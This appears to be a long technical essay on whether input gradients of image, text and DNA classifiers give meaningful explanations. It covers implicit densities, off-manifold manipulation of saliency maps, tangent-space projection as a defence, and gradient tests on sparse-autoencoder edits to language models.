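This estimate requires only the logits for the image and a few noisy copies. With too little noise, the estimate varies widely because ∇f·v doesn't quite average to zero over a few samples. The squared-gradient penalty reduces this variation by keeping ∇f small. Too much noise makes the second-order approximation inaccurate. Because the trace can decrease without limit, Srinivas and Fleuret also added a small penalty on the square of the estimate.

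In practice, this version of score matching trains the network to give the correct class a lower logit on a noisy image than on the clean one, and to keep that logit's gradient small. Both look a lot like training for robustness to noise.

### The CIFAR-100 experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used only the cross-entropy loss. Another added score matching, and a third added "anti-score-matching", which raised the trace up to a cap to worsen the implicit density. The fourth penalised the squared norm of the logit gradient, which is score matching without the trace term.

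To judge the densities, they generated images by following each network's logit gradients from random starting points. A separately trained classifier then labelled the images. The GAN-test score is the percentage of images it assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| With score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
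| With anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

None of the images looked realistic, though the ones from score matching and the gradient-norm penalty were smoother.

They also compared the implicit density of real images with that of noisy copies, which is easy because Z cancels from the ratio. The ordinary network gave noisy copies a higher density than real images. Anti-score-matching made this worse, while score matching and the gradient-norm penalty made it better. This is awkward for the hypothesis, which was meant to explain the ordinary network's structured gradients. That network's implicit density could still be accurate along the data manifold, because random noise moves an image almost entirely off the manifold and so barely tests the density along it. But the off-manifold part of the gradient would still need an explanation.

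Srinivas and Fleuret evaluated the saliency maps with the pixel perturbation test, scored on accuracy. They set the pixels that had the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and counted how many images the network still classified correctly. The networks trained with score matching and with the gradient-norm penalty did best, and the one trained with anti-score-matching did worst. But a network trained to tolerate noise may also tolerate replaced pixels, regardless of which ones are chosen.

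So in a second test, all four networks supplied gradients, but only the ordinary network classified the masked images. Gradients from the networks with score matching and the gradient-norm penalty identified the unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients. Experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, showed similar trends.

It is odd that one network's gradients would explain another network better than that network's own gradients. The density view can account for this, because gradients that describe the data should be useful for any classifier trained on that data. A more modest explanation is that any map scores well on the test if it covers the object and leaves out the background. An outline drawn by hand might also score well, even though it would contain no information about the ordinary network.

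### An experiment that varies only the shift

Besides changing the implicit density, the penalties lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points and changed how the networks responded to noise. The gradient-norm penalty beat score matching on the GAN-test, although it drops the term that rewards placing real images on peaks of the density. Smoothness alone might therefore explain the better maps. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why the gradient-norm penalty improves the density.

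The GAN-test scores are also unstable. In a supplementary experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret trained 20 networks with different weights on the score-matching and stability penalties. The scores ranged from 0.97 to 85.64 percent, and seven were below the ordinary network's 59.47. From a setting near the one in the table, increasing the stability weight tenfold cut the score from 73 to 41 percent, while accuracy fell by only one point. The 13-point gain from score matching in the table is therefore weak evidence. The 43-point loss from anti-score-matching is much larger, but that training makes the logit rise steeply when noise is added, so one would expect following its gradient to produce noisy images.

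A deeper problem with the word "implicit" is that a classifier's predictions do not determine a single density. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the density while leaving the predictions unchanged. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their method as using an extra degree of freedom in the logits. The density that Srinivas and Fleuret study therefore depends on the network's particular weights and cannot be recovered from its predictions alone.

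The same freedom allows a much cleaner experiment. One can freeze a trained classifier's weights, add the single output g(x) of a second network to every logit, and train only g with score matching. One can then train another g with anti-score-matching. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes a model of this form, with one energy for each class plus an energy that depends only on the input, and notes that it recovers the original class probabilities.

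All versions would assign the same probabilities to every input, so their accuracy, robustness and log-probability gradients would also be the same. If the maps became clearer as the density improved, the added clarity could not be information about how the classifier tells classes apart, because the classifier would not have changed. If the density improved but the maps hardly changed, that would be evidence against the density hypothesis. A large improvement in the density should be possible if the classifier is accurate. For a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right, setting g to log p_data(x) minus the log-sum-exp makes the density of every class exactly right too.

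### Do ordinary classifiers model their inputs?

Grathwohl and colleagues showed that a classifier's logits can define a good density model if the classifier is trained to do so. Alongside the cross-entropy loss, they trained p(x) by raising the log-sum-exp of the logits on real images and lowering it on samples drawn from the model by Langevin dynamics. The result, which they called a joint energy-based model, reached 72.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 74.2 for the same architecture without density training. On CIFAR-10, its generated images rivalled those of some dedicated generators of the time. Researchers have since made the training cheaper and more stable, but *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that nearly all of this work has been on images.

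Cross-entropy alone seems to do much less to fit the implicit model to the data. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) plotted the energy of a class around a real CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary classifier, the image had high energy and sat on a steep surface, with the low-energy region off to one side. In an adversarially trained classifier, the surface was lower and flatter. They also tracked how each weight update during adversarial training changed the energy of the altered images. The energy of the correct class fell consistently, but the change in the energy of the input alone, which is minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, fluctuated around zero. This is consistent with the fact that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss.

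One result from Zhu and colleagues supports the density view more than they suggest. Their robust classifier generated better images by following the logit gradient than by following the log-probability gradient. They attributed this to dropping the input energy, which might add noise unrelated to the class. But switching from the log-probability to the logit adds the log-sum-exp, the part that can be changed without changing predictions. Since the images improved, this part of the robust network probably contained useful information about the data. Srinivas and colleagues later compared robust networks' gradients with independent estimates of the data's score.

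Adversarial images provide evidence against a close match between the implicit density and the data. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, produce images with lower energy than the originals. The altered images are therefore more typical under the implicit density than real photographs. Attacks aimed at one chosen class had the opposite effect. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* also reports that untargeted attacks produce images with a higher implicit density than natural data.

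Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured the difference in energy between clean CIFAR-10 images and adversarial copies. In an ordinary classifier, the gap averaged 10.18, which corresponds to a factor of about 26,000 in density for a change that people would barely notice. A joint energy-based model reduced the gap only to 5.93, and standard adversarial training reduced it to 1.46. Jiang and colleagues describe adversarial images as having high energy. This can be consistent with the opposite finding by Mirza and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues plot the energy of an image together with a class. An attack can lower the correct class's logit while raising a wrong class's logit by more, which raises the energy for the correct class but lowers the energy of the input alone.

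The best evidence that ordinary logits do contain some density information comes from image generation. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, guided by an estimate of the data's score. To generate a particular class, it needs the score for that class, which *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) writes as

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(i | x)

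The diffusion model supplies the first term, so a classifier has to supply only its log-probability gradient. In theory, then, the free part of the classifier's logits should not help with guidance. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) rearranges the equation to estimate the ideal log-probability gradient, by subtracting a diffusion model's general score from its score for the class.

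Ma and colleagues found that including some of the free part of the gradient improved generated images. They guided a diffusion model with a publicly available ResNet and reduced the weight on the log-sum-exp by multiplying the logits inside it by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.5, half of any shift shared by all the logits stays in the guidance. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 6.20 to 5.27. If the free part were pure noise, including it should have made the images worse.

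But the smaller factor also stopped the guidance from fading late in the process, which Ma and colleagues had seen with a larger factor. Log-probability gradients fade in this way when a classifier is confident. Guiding with the log-odds gradient would distinguish between these explanations, because it neither fades nor contains the free part.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of whether density training improves attributions. They trained 11 joint energy-based models on ImageNet with the same architecture, raising the weight on density modelling from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared each model's attribution maps with maps of where people had clicked to mark the parts of a picture that identify the object. The match was best at a weight of 0.3. The attribution maps were diffuse and fragmented at a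 weight of 0, which is pure classification, and they lost focus again above 0.3.

Some density training therefore made the maps look more like human ones, as Srinivas and Fleuret would predict. The decline above 0.3 shows that more emphasis on density doesn't keep improving the maps, perhaps because modeling all images doesn't require singling out the features that separate one class from another. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they say still needs a direct test. Their experiment keeps the architecture fixed, but the predictions change with the weight, so it doesn't isolate the shared shift either. Maps can also agree with people's clicks without accurately showing what the network used.

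The models behind their maps worked on codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and the gradients reached the pixels through its decoder. A small change to a code can only move the image along the surface of images that the decoder produces. If that surface is close to the data manifold, the method removes most of the off-manifold component from the maps.

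## The view that gradients mostly record behaviour the data never fixed

Anders and colleagues argued in 2020 that the off-manifold part of a gradient is generally unrelated to the data, because training doesn't determine how a classifier responds off the data manifold. If so, removing that part loses little. Most directions in image space lead off the manifold, so most of an ordinary gradient would then describe responses that the training data didn't constrain.

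### Flat data and a biased loan model

An off-manifold change like the one to the thermometer classifier is possible whenever the data lie on a hyperplane. If every real input x satisfies n·x = b for some fixed vector n and number b, adding λ(n·x − b) to a logit changes no prediction on real data but changes the logit's gradient by λn. If the data satisfy several independent equations of this kind, the gradient can change freely in several directions.

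Anders and colleagues illustrated this with a bank that decides on loans by logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the inputs, called the logit. The inputs are gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and income, scaled so that the highest income is 1. Gender has a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Being a man instead of a woman adds 1.8 to the logit, while income adds at most 0.1, so the gradient correctly shows severe discrimination.

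The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It gives tax a weight of 0, so the gradient is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the logit:

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 × (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000)

Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but gender's share of the total absolute weight has fallen from 90 percent to 0.06 percent.

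Gradient times input has the same problem. For a man with an income of 0.5 who paid 0.2 in tax, it gives 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for tax. These add up to the correct logit of 0.95, and the two financial contributions together come to only 0.05. The bank can't reduce the gender entry this way, only make the other entries much larger, but that is enough to make gender look unimportant if people compare entries with one another or rescale a map before displaying it.

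### From flat data to curved data

The same trick works on a curved surface, which matters because real images don't lie on a flat plane. Suppose real inputs lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. Adding λ(x₁² + x₂² − 1)/2 to a logit leaves its value on the circle unchanged, but adds λx to the gradient at each point x there, which points straight outwards. If λ is a smooth function of x, the outward part of the gradient can take a different value at each point.

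Anders and colleagues proved a general version. Let the data manifold be a smooth, closed d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, and let f be any smooth function on it. For any smoothly varying choice of an off-manifold vector at each point of the surface, there is a smooth function F on the whole input space that equals f on the surface and whose gradient there has the chosen vectors as its off-manifold part. The function f fixes the tangent part of the gradient.

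The proof has three steps:

1. Near any point p of the surface, choose coordinates y₁, …, y_D in which the surface is flat, so that it consists of the points where the last D − d coordinates are all zero.
2. In that neighbourhood, define F_p as f(y₁, …, y_d) plus a sum of terms vᵢyᵢ, one for each off-manifold coordinate, where vᵢ is the derivative wanted in that coordinate. On the surface every such yᵢ is zero, so F_p equals f. The derivative with respect to yᵢ is vᵢ, as required. The derivatives along the surface are those of f, because every extra term still contains a factor yᵢ.
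3. Join the neighbourhoods with a partition of unity, a set of smooth non-negative weights ψ_p that sum to one near the surface, where each weight is zero outside its own neighbourhood. Define F as the sum of all the ψ_pF_p.

By the product rule, the gradient of F is the sum of ψ_p∇F_p plus the sum of F_p∇ψ_p. On the surface every F_p equals f, so the second sum is f times the gradient of the total weight, which is zero because the total weight is always one. The first sum is a weighted average of gradients that all have the required value, so it has that value too. Anders and colleagues couldn't find the result in the literature but suspected that differential geometers would find it obvious.

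### What "arbitrary" covers

Anders and colleagues used this theorem to bound the error with which an altered classifier can reproduce a target map. The off-manifold parts of the gradient and the target can match exactly, so any error comes from the d tangent components. If every component of both vectors lies between −0.5 and 0.5, no tangent component can be wrong by more than 1. The squared errors then sum to at most d, so their mean over all D coordinates is at most d/D. For the artificial digits with ten adjustable parameters and 1,024 pixels, the bound is about 0.01.

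Limiting each pixel's entry in the gradient to 0.5 doesn't limit the components along and across the manifold, which are the ones this argument uses. Suppose the images in a dataset vary in overall brightness, so that raising all 1,024 pixels together is a tangent direction. If the gradient is 0.5 at every pixel and the target is −0.5 at every pixel, the mean squared error is 1, and no change to the network's behaviour off the manifold can reduce it.

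A small error doesn't guarantee a good likeness either. A target with ten pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero has a mean square of only 0.0024, so a blank map would be within the bound of 0.01.

Comparing the directions of the gradient and the target shows more clearly how closely they can match. The target is the sum of a tangent part and an off-manifold part. The altered classifier's gradient must keep its original tangent part, but it can include any multiple of the target's off-manifold part. As the multiple grows, the cosine similarity between gradient and target (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) approaches the length of the target's off-manifold part divided by the length of the whole target. A target unrelated to the digits would have a tangent part about a tenth as long as the target itself, so the similarity could approach 0.995. A target that lies entirely in tangent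 directions has no off-manifold part to enlarge.

In the two-thermometer example, the warm logit has gradient (3, 1), and changing the logit off the diagonal can turn this gradient into any vector of the form (2 + a, 2 − a). The gradient map can therefore attribute the logit to either thermometer alone, or give the two readings opposite signs. But its entries always add up to 4, so it can't be blank or show both readings as evidence against warm. A shared shift could produce either of those maps.

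### Tests on image classifiers

The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a neural network of ordinary size can compute it. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) had already given some evidence that one could. Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers so that saliency maps highlighted uninformative regions, while accuracy fell by about 2 percent.

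Anders and colleagues trained altered copies of classifiers for small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and the photographs in CIFAR-10. The target map was always a picture of the number 42. The altered maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means the images are identical. Anders and colleagues summarise the effect on predictions as an output error of about 0.001 and a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percentage points, but their detailed results vary by dataset.

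| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy of altered networks (%) | Mean squared change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97 | 98.84–98.96 | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72 | 94.48–94.68 | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47 | 91.53–92.08 | 0.006–0.009 |

The results on MNIST and FashionMNIST are close to what the theorem guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the altered networks lost between 0.4 and 0.9 points of accuracy, so their predictions stayed only roughly the same.

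The altered maps also appeared on test images, which suggests that the alteration applied to the surface on which the images lie. Results on training images alone would be weaker evidence, because a network with enough capacity could memorise a separate gradient for each training image, with or without a manifold. Integrated Gradients also showed the 42, although the theorem doesn't cover that method because its straight path from a black image passes through inputs off the manifold.

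### Projecting gradients onto the manifold

If only the off-manifold part of a gradient can be changed, the obvious defence is to discard that part. Anders and colleagues proposed doing this by projecting each gradient onto the tangent space of the data manifold.

The projection is the same for any two classifiers that agree on the manifold. Along any path that stays on the manifold, the two classifiers' logits are equal at every point, so they change at the same rate. That rate is the dot product of the gradient with the direction of the path. Since paths run in every tangent direction, the two gradients have the same dot product with every tangent vector, and therefore the same tangent projection.

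In the loan example, the off-manifold direction is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing this component from the original gradient, (0.9, 0.1, 0), gives about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Removing it from the altered gradient, (0.9, 400.1, −1000), gives the same result, and gender is again by far the largest entry.

The projected map gives tax some credit, although the original classifier did not use tax. This is unavoidable, because no applicant's data could be used to tell whether a classifier uses income or tax. How the credit is divided between them also depends on the units. If the bank rescaled tax to have the same range as income, the projection would be (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Measured by gradient times input, the split between income and tax would change from 86:14 to 50:50, although no decision had changed. The data do fix the combined effect of income and tax rising together, which is 0.1 in either case.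 Images are less affected because all pixels share the same units.

Applying the method to images requires estimating the tangent directions at each image. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional plane to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. In CIFAR-10, an image's nearest neighbours were entirely different pictures, so they instead trained an autoencoder for each class and used the directions in which its decoder's output changed most. That took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they left larger datasets such as ImageNet, which they described as computationally demanding and challenging, for future work.

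The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked much alike, which supports the claim that the alterations were mostly off the manifold. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to alter the projected maps. These maps moved towards the target much less than unprojected maps had, even when training gave the target more than twice as much weight. If the projection had been exact and the predictions identical, the maps couldn't have moved at all. The remaining movement must come from errors in the estimated tangent directions or from small changes in the outputs, because even a tiny change can have a steep slope along the manifold.

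Projected maps were also less noisy, which Anders and colleagues took as a sign that training leaves off-manifold components "essentially chosen at random". But a clean appearance is weak evidence that a map explains anything. Bordt and colleagues found that even a random vector looks structured if it lies in the tangent space, because it depicts some realistic change to the image. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

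A test on FashionMNIST gives better evidence. Anders and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, filled the gaps from the surrounding image, and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. They report that projected maps did well.

### Noisy data

Measurements always contain some noise, so real inputs don't satisfy n·x = b exactly. If the noise spreads the data through all D dimensions, the theorem no longer applies as stated, because two smooth classifiers that agree throughout a full-dimensional region have the same gradient everywhere inside it.

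There is still a trade-off between how much the gradient changes and how much the predictions change. In the bank's altered classifier, an error of 0.001 in the recorded tax shifts the logit by 1, which is more than half the gap between men and women. But the bank could use a multiplier of 10 instead of 1,000. The weights would then be (0.9, 4.1, −10), so gender would still have only 6 percent of the total absolute weight, and the same error would shift the logit by 0.01.

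The smoothness argument used earlier against the sine wave gives a general limit on how much gradients can differ. If two classifiers' logits agree to within ε at points a distance σ on either side of the manifold, and neither logit has curvature above L, their gradients can differ by at most ε/σ + Lσ in that direction. The bank's classifiers are linear, so L is zero. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.001, the limit is 10, which is exactly the change in the weight on tax. Noise therefore limits how much someone can change the gradient, but the limit is large when the noise is small.

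*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) examines whether training on noisy data determines the off-manifold behaviour of an unmanipulated network, for data on a flat surface. Without noise, the first-layer weights that respond to off-manifold directions have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values unless training includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights.

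In linear regression with N training examples and noise of size σ, the best-fitting off-manifold weight is typically about 1/(σ√N). If σ is 0.01, it takes 10,000 examples to bring this weight down to about 1. The weight grows as the noise shrinks, because fitting chance correlations between smaller noise and the labels takes a larger weight. Gradient descent also takes time proportional to 1/σ² to get near the best fit, so a network's weights may stay close to their initial values even when the data would eventually determine them.

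Nonlinear networks needed even more data. In experiments by He and colleagues, the squared variation of a linear network's output off the surface fell as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. For ReLU networks it fell roughly as 1/N^0.4, so halving it required between five and six times as many examples instead of twice as many.

They also took a digit classifier with 98.14 percent accuracy on MNIST and changed the first-layer weights that respond to the direction in which the images varied least. The network's output for the digit 2 stayed the same on the images they tested, and began to change only when they moved an image in that direction. Noise in real image collections is evidently not always large enough to fix a network's behaviour in the directions that vary least.

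### Estimating the manifold

Someone can alter a network without knowing the data manifold, because training on real images preserves the predictions. Undoing the alteration by projection does require knowing the manifold, and small errors in estimating it can matter a great deal.

Suppose an auditor estimates the bank's tax rate as 0.402 instead of 0.4. The estimated off-manifold direction is (0, 0.402, −1), about a tenth of a degree from the true one. Projecting the altered gradient with this estimate gives (0.9, −1.64, −0.66), in which income outranks gender and seems to count against the applicant. The off-manifold part is so large that the small fraction the error leaves behind outweighs the real signal. The same error would hardly change the original classifier's projection, so the method is most sensitive to estimation errors when someone has made a large alteration.

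Estimating tangent directions takes less computation than it did in 2020. *GeoEdit* (2026) describes a way to find them with an existing diffusion model and no further training. The method makes many small random changes to the noise from which the model generates an image, then takes the main directions in which the resulting images vary. The paper also gives a bound on the error in the estimated directions. Because the method was designed for editing images, it is unclear whether it is accurate enough to clean up a heavily altered gradient. It also can't show whether natural photographs lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

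For some data, we know part of the geometry exactly. Networks that take DNA sequences as input usually represent each position by four numbers, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T. The number is 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others, so the four always sum to 1. Adding λ times (their sum − 1) to the output therefore changes no prediction on real sequences, but adds λ to all four gradient entries at that position.

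*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this freedom by subtracting the mean of the gradient's four entries from each one, which takes one line of code. For example, a gradient of (5, 4, 4, 3) becomes (1, 0, 0, −1). Of the 5 for base A, 4 came from a change in which all four inputs rise together, which never happens in real data. This is the same calculation as subtracting the mean unembedding vector to remove a shared shift, applied to inputs instead of outputs.

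The correction consistently improved saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on synthetic sequences whose important positions were known. The true signals improved most where the original gradient pointed furthest off the surface. Networks that started with larger random weights also had larger off-surface gradients, as the analysis by He and colleagues predicts. This is good evidence that off-surface components can be mostly noise in unaltered networks, although the data had an unusually simple geometry.

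### Isolated data points

Gradients can be changed most freely when the real inputs are isolated points. A single point is a manifold of dimension zero and has no tangent directions, so the data fix no part of the gradient. To change the gradient at a point x₀ by any vector a, one can add a·(x − x₀) to the logit, multiplied by a smooth function that is 1 near x₀ and falls to zero before reaching any other data point. The output at x₀ stays the same because x − x₀ is zero there. The tangent projection of the gradient is zero for every classifier in this case, so it is stable but contains no information about the classifier.

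Gender in the loan example is an input of this kind, because it only takes the values 1 and −1. If the bank could use a nonlinear classifier, it could replace the term 0.9g, where g is gender, with 0.45(3g − g³). This also equals 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, but its slope is zero at both values. The gradient's gender component would therefore be zero for every applicant, even though the classifier would discriminate exactly as before.

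The projected gradient of (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) therefore depends on treating gender as continuous. That is reasonable for logistic regression, where the difference between men and women determines the weight on gender. In general, though, the data lie on two separate lines, one for each gender, and the only tangent direction is the one in which income and tax rise together. The correct projection is then (0, 0.086, 0.034), which no longer shows the discrimination.

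Text has the same structure. A network that reads text first turns each word into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Since the vocabulary is finite, real sentences of a given length correspond to a finite set of points in a continuous space. The gradient describes movements towards embeddings that belong to no word. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered text classifiers so that gradient attributions moved to uninformative words, while predictions stayed the same on 98 to 99 percent of examples.

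Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, tried to recover a useful signal without locating a manifold. They represented each film review as 32,000 numbers, 64 for each of 500 words, and found that about 6,000 dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. For a simplified two-layer network, they proved that if two copies start from different random weights, the off-manifold parts of their gradients are almost uncorrelated. They therefore trained several classifiers on the same kind of data, excluded words with unusually large gradients, and selected the words on which the classifiers' gradients agreed.

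In a negative review, the words with the largest gradients were neutral, while this method picked out words from phrases such as "poor story". The examples are encouraging but few. The method also has a conceptual limitation, because agreement among classifiers shows what any such network would learn from the data. If one classifier relies on an odd cue that the others don't use, the method would tend to leave it out, even though an auditor may be looking for exactly that cue.

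DNA sequences are also isolated points, because each position in a real sequence holds exactly one base. Subtracting the mean gradient at each position removes one arbitrary direction, but the corrected gradient still measures how the output changes with a small step towards a mixture of bases. A more direct alternative is to replace one base with another and run the network again. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that this needs no correction, because it compares outputs only at valid sequences.

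### Why changing the output is not enough

Switching to log-probabilities or logit differences doesn't help here, because the probabilities themselves change off the manifold. The loan model has only one logit, so the change in its gradient can't come from a shift shared across logits. For the man with an income of 0.5, the gradient of the log-probability of approval goes from about (0.25, 0.03, 0) to (0.25, 112, −279).

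Tangent projection has the opposite weakness, as the thermometers showed, because it doesn't remove a shared shift. Only the last quantity in this table withstands both kinds of change:

| Quantity | After a shared shift | After a change off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | Can change | Can change |
| Log-probability gradient | Stays the same | Can change |
| Tangent projection of the logit gradient | Can change | Stays the same |
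| Tangent projection of the log-probability gradient | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The same reasoning applies to gradients with respect to a language model's internal activations if real text produces activations in only a small part of the available space.

An auditor can look for a change off the manifold by trying unrealistic inputs. For example, both of the bank's linear classifiers give a 0.30 probability of approval to a woman with an income of 0.5 who paid the expected tax of 0.2. If a clerk enters her tax as 0, the original classifier still gives 0.30, but the altered one gives almost exactly 1.

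Unrealistic inputs can also mislead an auditor who uses them to check a map. Overwriting income while leaving tax alone changes the altered logit by hundreds, so a perturbation test would confirm that income matters far more than gender. Sarpong and Commey list such off-manifold perturbations among the common reasons attribution methods fail. A better check is to change only the gender on the woman's form. A man with the same income and tax is a realistic applicant, so both classifiers must give him the same prediction, and the probability of approval rises from 0.30 to 0.72 in both.

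## The view that gradients correctly measure sensitivity

For a fixed network and a chosen output f, the gradient at x satisfies

f(x + tv) ≈ f(x) + t ∇f(x)·v

for every direction v, and the error shrinks faster than the step size t. Defenders of input gradients take this to be all that a gradient measures. On their view, the manipulations described so far produced different networks, and the gradients correctly changed with them.

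This defence applies even to the bank's altered loan model, whose gradient of (0.9, 400.1, −1000) looked fraudulent because the decisions had not changed. A clerk's mistake in the tax field can turn a refusal into an approval, and anyone who deploys the altered model ought to know that. Tangent projection would hide this sensitivity, because it gives the original and altered models the same attributions.

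On this view, gradients are also correct when the same term is added to every logit. If someone adds 50x₂ to each logit, the first logit does rise by an extra 50 for each unit of x₂. A reader who mistakes this for a change in the prediction has differentiated the wrong output. They could use the difference between two logits instead, where the added term cancels.

This view can also explain why equally accurate networks get different explanations. Suppose one network reads only the first of two matching thermometers and another reads only the second. Their predictions agree on real data because the thermometers match, but a faithful ranking must put a different thermometer first for each network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when features are collinear, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Gradient rankings lack stability,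 which seems the right property to give up if the aim is to describe one particular network.

### Changes that no camera would produce

Adversarial images show that off-manifold sensitivity has practical consequences. Suppose an image has 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1, and every entry in the gradient of some logit difference has size 0.1. Moving each coordinate up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the logit difference by about 0.06, because most of the small effects cancel. Moving each coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its gradient entry's sign raises the logit difference by about 3.1, because all 3,072 effects add up. That multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 22, and a person would barely notice the change to the image.

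Attackers use this method, often in several smaller steps, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to it. In the example, the step is parallel to the gradient, so if the gradient points mostly off the data manifold, the step does too. Random initial weights may have produced much of that sensitivity, but the network still misclassifies the altered image. Calling the off-manifold part of a gradient "noise" is therefore misleading when predicting how the network will behave under attack.

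### Explanations as local approximations

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalised the view that gradients measure sensitivity. Srinivas also co-wrote the earlier proof that a shift shared by all logits can change a logit's gradient arbitrarily. The two papers are compatible because Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju take the output as given and ask how best to describe its behaviour.

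They treat an explanation as a simple function, usually g(x) = w·x, that should imitate the network near an input x₀. Someone has to specify what "near" means, so they choose a distribution of perturbations ξ. For additive noise, they then choose w to minimise the average of

‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖²

The best w is the average gradient over the perturbed inputs. With Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, it becomes the plain gradient. If the perturbation instead multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, a similar calculation gives Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Restricting that number to values just below 1 gives gradient times input.

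This helps explain why attribution methods disagree so much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In Han and colleagues' framework, two methods can both be accurate and still disagree because they approximate the network over different perturbations.

No explanation is accurate over all perturbations unless the network is as simple as the explanation. Take f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, explained at x₀ = 0. The gradient there is zero, so the linear explanation is g(x) = 0. Its error is at most 0.01 when x is within 0.1 of zero, but reaches 1 at x = 1. Another slope doesn't help, because it can reduce the error at one end of the range only by increasing it at the other. Han and colleagues proved a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. If an explanation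 is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error, over all inputs, of the best approximation by any function of the same simple kind.

They illustrated the theorem with a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country. For each method, they perturbed the features it ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they added Gaussian noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. When they replaced the features with zeros, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and several methods based on removing features did best. A benchmark that favours gradients is therefore weak evidence for them unless its perturbations match the intended use.

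To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad do this for continuous inputs, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input return each weight multiplied by its input. For binary inputs they rule out gradients, because an infinitesimal change to such an input is meaningless. They therefore accept the objection raised by the earlier example, in which a loan model discriminated by gender although the gradient's gender entry was zero.

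### Predicting the effects of edits to language models

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradients against actual edits to language models. Each layer of a language model represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands, plus an error term. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope it stands for something recognisable, such as a particular language. A given latent's strength in this sum is zero for most tokens.

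Researchers often find the latents behind a behaviour by correlating each latent's strength with the model's answers. They then use those latents to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation, while ablation sets the latent's strength to zero. Guo and colleagues asked whether correlations predict the effects of these interventions, and whether gradients predict them better.

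The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public sparse autoencoder of between 16,384 and 131,072 latents at one layer. Five of the eleven tasks tested factual recall: capitals in two formats, national languages, birthplaces and occupations. The others were antonyms, last letters of words, addition, subtraction, and two tasks that required using a pattern or name from the prompt. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, standardised within each task. Shifting all the logits equally doesn't change log-probabilities, so such a shift could not have affected the results.

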